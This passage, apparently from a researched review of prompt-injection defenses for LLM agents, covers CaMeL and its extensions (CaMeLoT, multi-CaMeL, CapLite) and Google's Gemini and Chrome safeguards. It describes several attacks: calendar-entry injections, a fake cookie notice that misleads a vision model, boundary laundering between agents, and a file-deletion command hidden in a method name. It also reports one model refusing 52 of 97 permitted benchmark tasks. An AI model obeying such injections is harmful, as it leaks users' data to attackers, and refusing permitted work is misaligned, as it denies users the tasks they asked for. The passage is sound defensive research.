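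The Sanitizer's fall from a perfect score fits this argument, as do the adaptive attacks in Google DeepMind's Gemini study. Tramèr agrees about the underlying weakness. He told Schmidt Sciences that models have become quite a bit better at distinguishing instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

The argument is weaker as a case against using detectors at all. Willison called a 99% detection rate "useless", which is too strong if the detector is one layer among several. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that detectors can give guarantees, but they accept that detectors make attacks harder. Harder attacks take more effort and leave more failed attempts for a defender to notice. More importantly, CaMeL does not protect the hotel recommendation or the email summary, so for those a model that resists most injections is much better than one that resists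 few. Aktagon recommends combining CaMeL with model-level defenses for a similar reason. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) goes further and classes CaMeL itself as defense in depth, because it separates the models and checks each tool call.

Willison's standard is also a problem for CaMeL, because a tired user who approves tool calls is a fallible detector too, and probably catches far fewer than 99% of attacks. Willison acknowledged this, mentioning Troy Hunt, a security researcher who had fallen for a phishing email the month before while jet-lagged. Willison was also "deeply nervous" about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies, since after two decades in the field he still had not fully worked out Amazon's system for managing cloud permissions. He hoped for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Without these, users would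 have to make many of the hardest decisions, and the guarantee would cover only the decisions that policies can settle.

### The design patterns of June 2025

Two months later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turned the idea behind CaMeL into a general principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its developers must make it impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. The agent's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that carries private data to an attacker. They doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could offer reliable guarantees, so they described six patterns for building more limited agents that could.

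| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the attacker's text is only in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent settles its tool calls before reading untrusted data | The content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
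| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only through variable names | The values of those variables |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a complete program before reading untrusted data | The values that the program passes along |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database query, but not the wording of the answer |

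"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" uses CaMeL as its example of the code-then-execute pattern. The pattern alone does not satisfy the paper's principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger consequential actions. If a user asks an agent to email the day's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient but can rewrite the email. CaMeL uses labels and policies to control such flows, so a developer who copies only the program-writing part gets much less protection.

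Many applications do not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications and matched code-then-execute to only two, an email and calendar assistant and a booking assistant. Both have to combine tools in ways that are hard to list in advance. A customer service chatbot can often choose from a short list of actions, and a program that sorts invoices can use map-reduce, where a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

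In his post on the work of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison called their approach very realistic. He acknowledged that giving up agents that can do anything is an unpopular trade-off, but thought that accepting it openly made their work more credible. As a rule of thumb, he treats anyone who can put text into a model's input as having full control over what the model does next, including its tool calls.

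Willison had the same suspicion about one of their suggestions, a coding agent that learns about outside software only through a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. He wondered whether an attacker could still fit an instruction into a method name, and gave the example `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which alludes to a command for deleting files.

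## Later tests, extensions and Google's own practice, to late 2026

AgentDojo suits CaMeL fairly well. Its tools take fixed arguments, a single agent does all the work, and most of the programs are short. During 2026, several groups tested the design under harder conditions.

### Planning for an unseen screen

A computer-use agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It normally chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. CaMeL's privileged model has to plan every click in advance because it must not see the screen, where a web page or document may contain an attacker's text.

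In January 2026 Foerster and colleagues, including two of CaMeL's designers, showed that this can work. Their privileged model writes one long program with a branch for each situation it predicts. Before a click, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen and a quarantined language model compare that description with the predicted screen, such as one showing a cookie notice. The programs contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches on average, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run.

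The headline result is that the protected agent kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With a limit of 15 steps, an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that can be graded automatically. For each of these, Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write five plans, and they counted the task as solved if any of the five worked. The protected agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks (57%) by this measure, and 31 (28.4%) with one plan per task. They describe the best-of-five figure as an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the right plan. On a real computer, a failed plan may also have sent a message or changed a file before the next one starts.

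The reported improvement of up to 19% for UI-TARS, a small open model, compares three attempts with CaMeL to one attempt without it. With one attempt each, the protected agent completed about 22% of all tasks and the undefended agent completed 24.4%, even though a much larger model wrote the protected agent's plans.

Security is also weaker when an agent works on a screen. A developer can write a policy for `send_email` because it always sends an email, but a click may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies and relied on control-flow integrity, which also guarantees less here because a planned click can have so many different effects.

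In one demonstration, an advertisement was made to look like a cookie notice. Most plans for web tasks include a step that dismisses such notices. The vision model took the advertisement for a real one, and the agent clicked through to a site of the attacker's choosing. In another attack, small changes to an image made the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped only some of the false notices. A second vision model could not reliably catch them without also blocking legitimate tasks. Attackers still could not add steps to the plan, but preventing them from steering it between existing branches depended on the kind of fallible detector that CaMeL was meant to replace.

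The same study adapted FIDES, the Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues. In the version tested, the planner writes one action at a time and sees variable names instead of tool results. It could not choose between branches from variable names alone, so Foerster and colleagues also let it see yes-or-no answers about the screen. They capped the number of answers because enough of them could reveal everything on the screen. On 60 tasks, FIDES succeeded 33.3% of the time with one attempt and 66.7% with five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. FIDES used so many because its planner rereads the whole history at every step.

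### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies just before each tool call, so a program may complete several steps and then stop at a forbidden one, leaving the task unfinished. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented in September 2026, adds a check before the first step.

It converts the privileged model's program into a finite-state model, with a state for each point in the program and arrows to whatever may run next. Each state records which tool the program calls there and whether the arguments come from trusted sources. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through such a structure, then tests the program against a set of rules. The policy on changing a bank password becomes:

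`AG(call_update_password → password_trusted)`

`A` means "on every path" and `G` means "at every point", so the rule requires a trusted password wherever the program might change it. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to revise the program. No tool has run by then, so the feedback contains no text from an attacker, which avoids the risk Garby and colleagues saw in CaMeL's error messages.

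The rules can also cover the order of events, which is hard to express in policies that check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a company's security alerts. It should get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. They wrote seven faulty plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference but does not measure how often it matters.

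An early check has less information. For example, nobody knows who wrote a calendar entry or who may read it until the agent opens it. CaMeLoT treats values whose author is not yet known as untrusted, which blocks some safe programs, and leaves CaMeL's ordinary checks to determine who may read them. It could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues took from CaMeL.

They also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL passed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51. CaMeL's score is lower than the 77% reported for the original tests, but the two are not directly comparable because Haiku is a small model and CaMeL's results depend heavily on how well the privileged model programs. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed the program to run, but it did not do what the user wanted.

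Policies account for much of the remainder. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks, which Nikolaou and colleagues counted as not passed, although CaMeL can also ask the user to approve a blocked call. If a user had approved all 17 and the programs had then worked, CaMeL would have completed 66 tasks, or 68%. The test contained no attacks, so these 17 interruptions would not have prevented any.

### When one agent instructs another

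Many newer systems use an orchestrator, an agent that hands parts of a task to specialized agents. In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. They asked a system of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained an injected instruction, and the orchestrator had them summarized. Neither agent's privileged model saw the text. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and added an email to an outside address.

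Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove it is hard to avoid. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which can read untrusted data, and any agent can use the result of one call in the next. If the agent that reads the data has an agent below it, it can pass the data down as an instruction. If it has only an agent above it, that agent can receive the data and send it back down as a new request. Either way, untrusted text can reach a privileged model.

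The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a written instruction, which the receiving privileged model reads, and data, which that model can use only by variable name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when passed to the next agent.

They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases and five models, and turned CaMeL's policies off. Across the models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack, and the attack success rate without CaMeL.

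| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, separate CaMeL | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's task scores exclude the 52 of 97 tasks it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. With those included, it completed 69.1% of tasks without CaMeL and 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

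Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 to 16 percentage points on top of the large loss from ordinary CaMeL. Most failures occurred, as with single agents, because the need for a further step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program continued without adjusting for the difference.

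Almost all of the security gain came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so adding it reduced completed tasks by about 20 points with no measured security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model is immune. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas people in Dziemian and colleagues' competition adapted their attacks and succeeded against every model. Still, a developer who uses CaMeL with a strong model now accepts a definite loss in completed tasks for protection against attacks that this benchmark doesn't include.

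### Small models and a simpler rule

Someone who runs an agent on a laptop or phone may have to use a much weaker model. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. CaMeL's designers had suggested a small model only for the quarantined role, but in these tests the same small model also had to write the programs.

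In tests by Xu and colleagues, eight of the models failed to produce a working program in more than 15% of runs, even after as many as ten rounds of repair. Granite-4.2-8B failed in 68% of runs because it returned no code at all. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made programming harder.

CaMeL's security held up much better than its usefulness. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them with a single model. Xu and colleagues compared it with Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, which let through 676, 435 and 214 attacks respectively. In those defenses, the agent's own model decides what to allow, for example by writing the policy. In CaMeL, the model writes the program but people write the policies, so a weak model's mistakes mostly cause tasks to fail.

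Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, CapLite, that needs neither a program nor hand-written policies. Before reading any untrusted data, the model commits to a list of actions that change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. It can then look up information but cannot add to the list. Ordinary software allows each action only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient, the amount or the file. Fixed rules applied to the tools' descriptions determine which arguments need this check.

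Under this rule, a request to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder would always need the user's confirmation, because the request does not contain the address. The rule does not restrict the message text, so an attacker could influence what the agent writes to a recipient the user has named. CapLite also has no labels for who may read which data.

| | Undefended | CaMeL | CapLite |
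|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks, of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

Under attack, CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with 18% of the tokens. Xu and colleagues counted every request for confirmation as a failure, but these requests made up only 8–12% of CapLite's failures. CapLite failed more often because the model left a necessary action off its list.

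CaMeL did better than CapLite when the model could write code. With Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%, because CaMeL's programs can loop over records and branch on the results. Xu and colleagues did not test the large commercial models, where this advantage might be greater. They also left out attacks that only try to put a false sentence in the agent's answer. Neither system stops these attacks.

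### Did Google concede that model-level defenses fail?

Google continued to have AI models police themselves after it introduced CaMeL, although Schneier quoted an article saying that CaMeL "abandons the failed strategy" of doing so. TechSpot reported that Google might have found a permanent fix for prompt injection, which was more than CaMeL's designers had claimed.

In May 2025, two months after the CaMeL paper, Google DeepMind presented Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family to date, largely because of adversarial training. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described further layers around the trained model. Classifiers filter suspected instructions out of emails and files. Text added to the prompt reminds Gemini to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and blocks external images, which an attacker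 could use to steal data. Gemini asks the user before taking some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.

Google was still updating its defenses against new attacks in April 2026. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Google's teams collect new attacks from their own testers, outside researchers and published reports. They generate variants of each attack and use them to retrain the classifiers and harden Gemini. For quick repairs, they use fixed rules on links, confirmations and the sequence of tools an agent may use, because changing a rule is faster than retraining a model. Gavish reported that hardening had made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient, but gave no figures.

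Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in May 2025 that a model's own resistance to prompt injection is not sufficient alone. Nasr and colleagues' success in breaking 12 defenses that October supports this. Adversarial training still roughly halved the average success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini, which is valuable if another layer can stop some of the rest. Google's continued investment in training is consistent with the researchers' view that an agent needs both model-level and system-level protection, though it does not prove that training works well.

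### CaMeL's influence on Chrome

CaMeL's clearest influence on a product is in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern partly inspired. The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes an action. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives a description of the action but not the page's unfiltered content, and vetoes the action if it does not serve the user's goal. After a veto, the main model tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

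This uses CaMeL's separation of models but lacks its guarantee. The model that plans also reads the untrusted pages, so an attacker can change the plan. Whether the resulting action goes ahead depends partly on whether another model approves it. If the user wants a T-shirt and a page causes the planner to choose an overpriced one, the purchase may still look consistent with the request. The critic is more like the classifier in the Gemini study that read only the user's request and the response. That classifier was one of the two defenses that remained effective in the study.

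Chrome adds some firmer limits. A component that is not exposed to untrusted web content selects the sites relevant to the task, and the browser blocks the agent from the others. The full design separates read-only sites from those where the agent may also click and type, but the first version did not. A fixed check limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, so that the model cannot leak private data by writing it into an address. The agent also needs the user's permission to visit banking or medical sites or to sign in with a saved password, and it is designed to stop before making a purchase or sending a message.

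*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still listed the critic in August 2026 among the protections for auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating web tasks. Parker wrote that Google measures attack success rates against these defenses after each engineering change, but neither post gives the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the critic adds.
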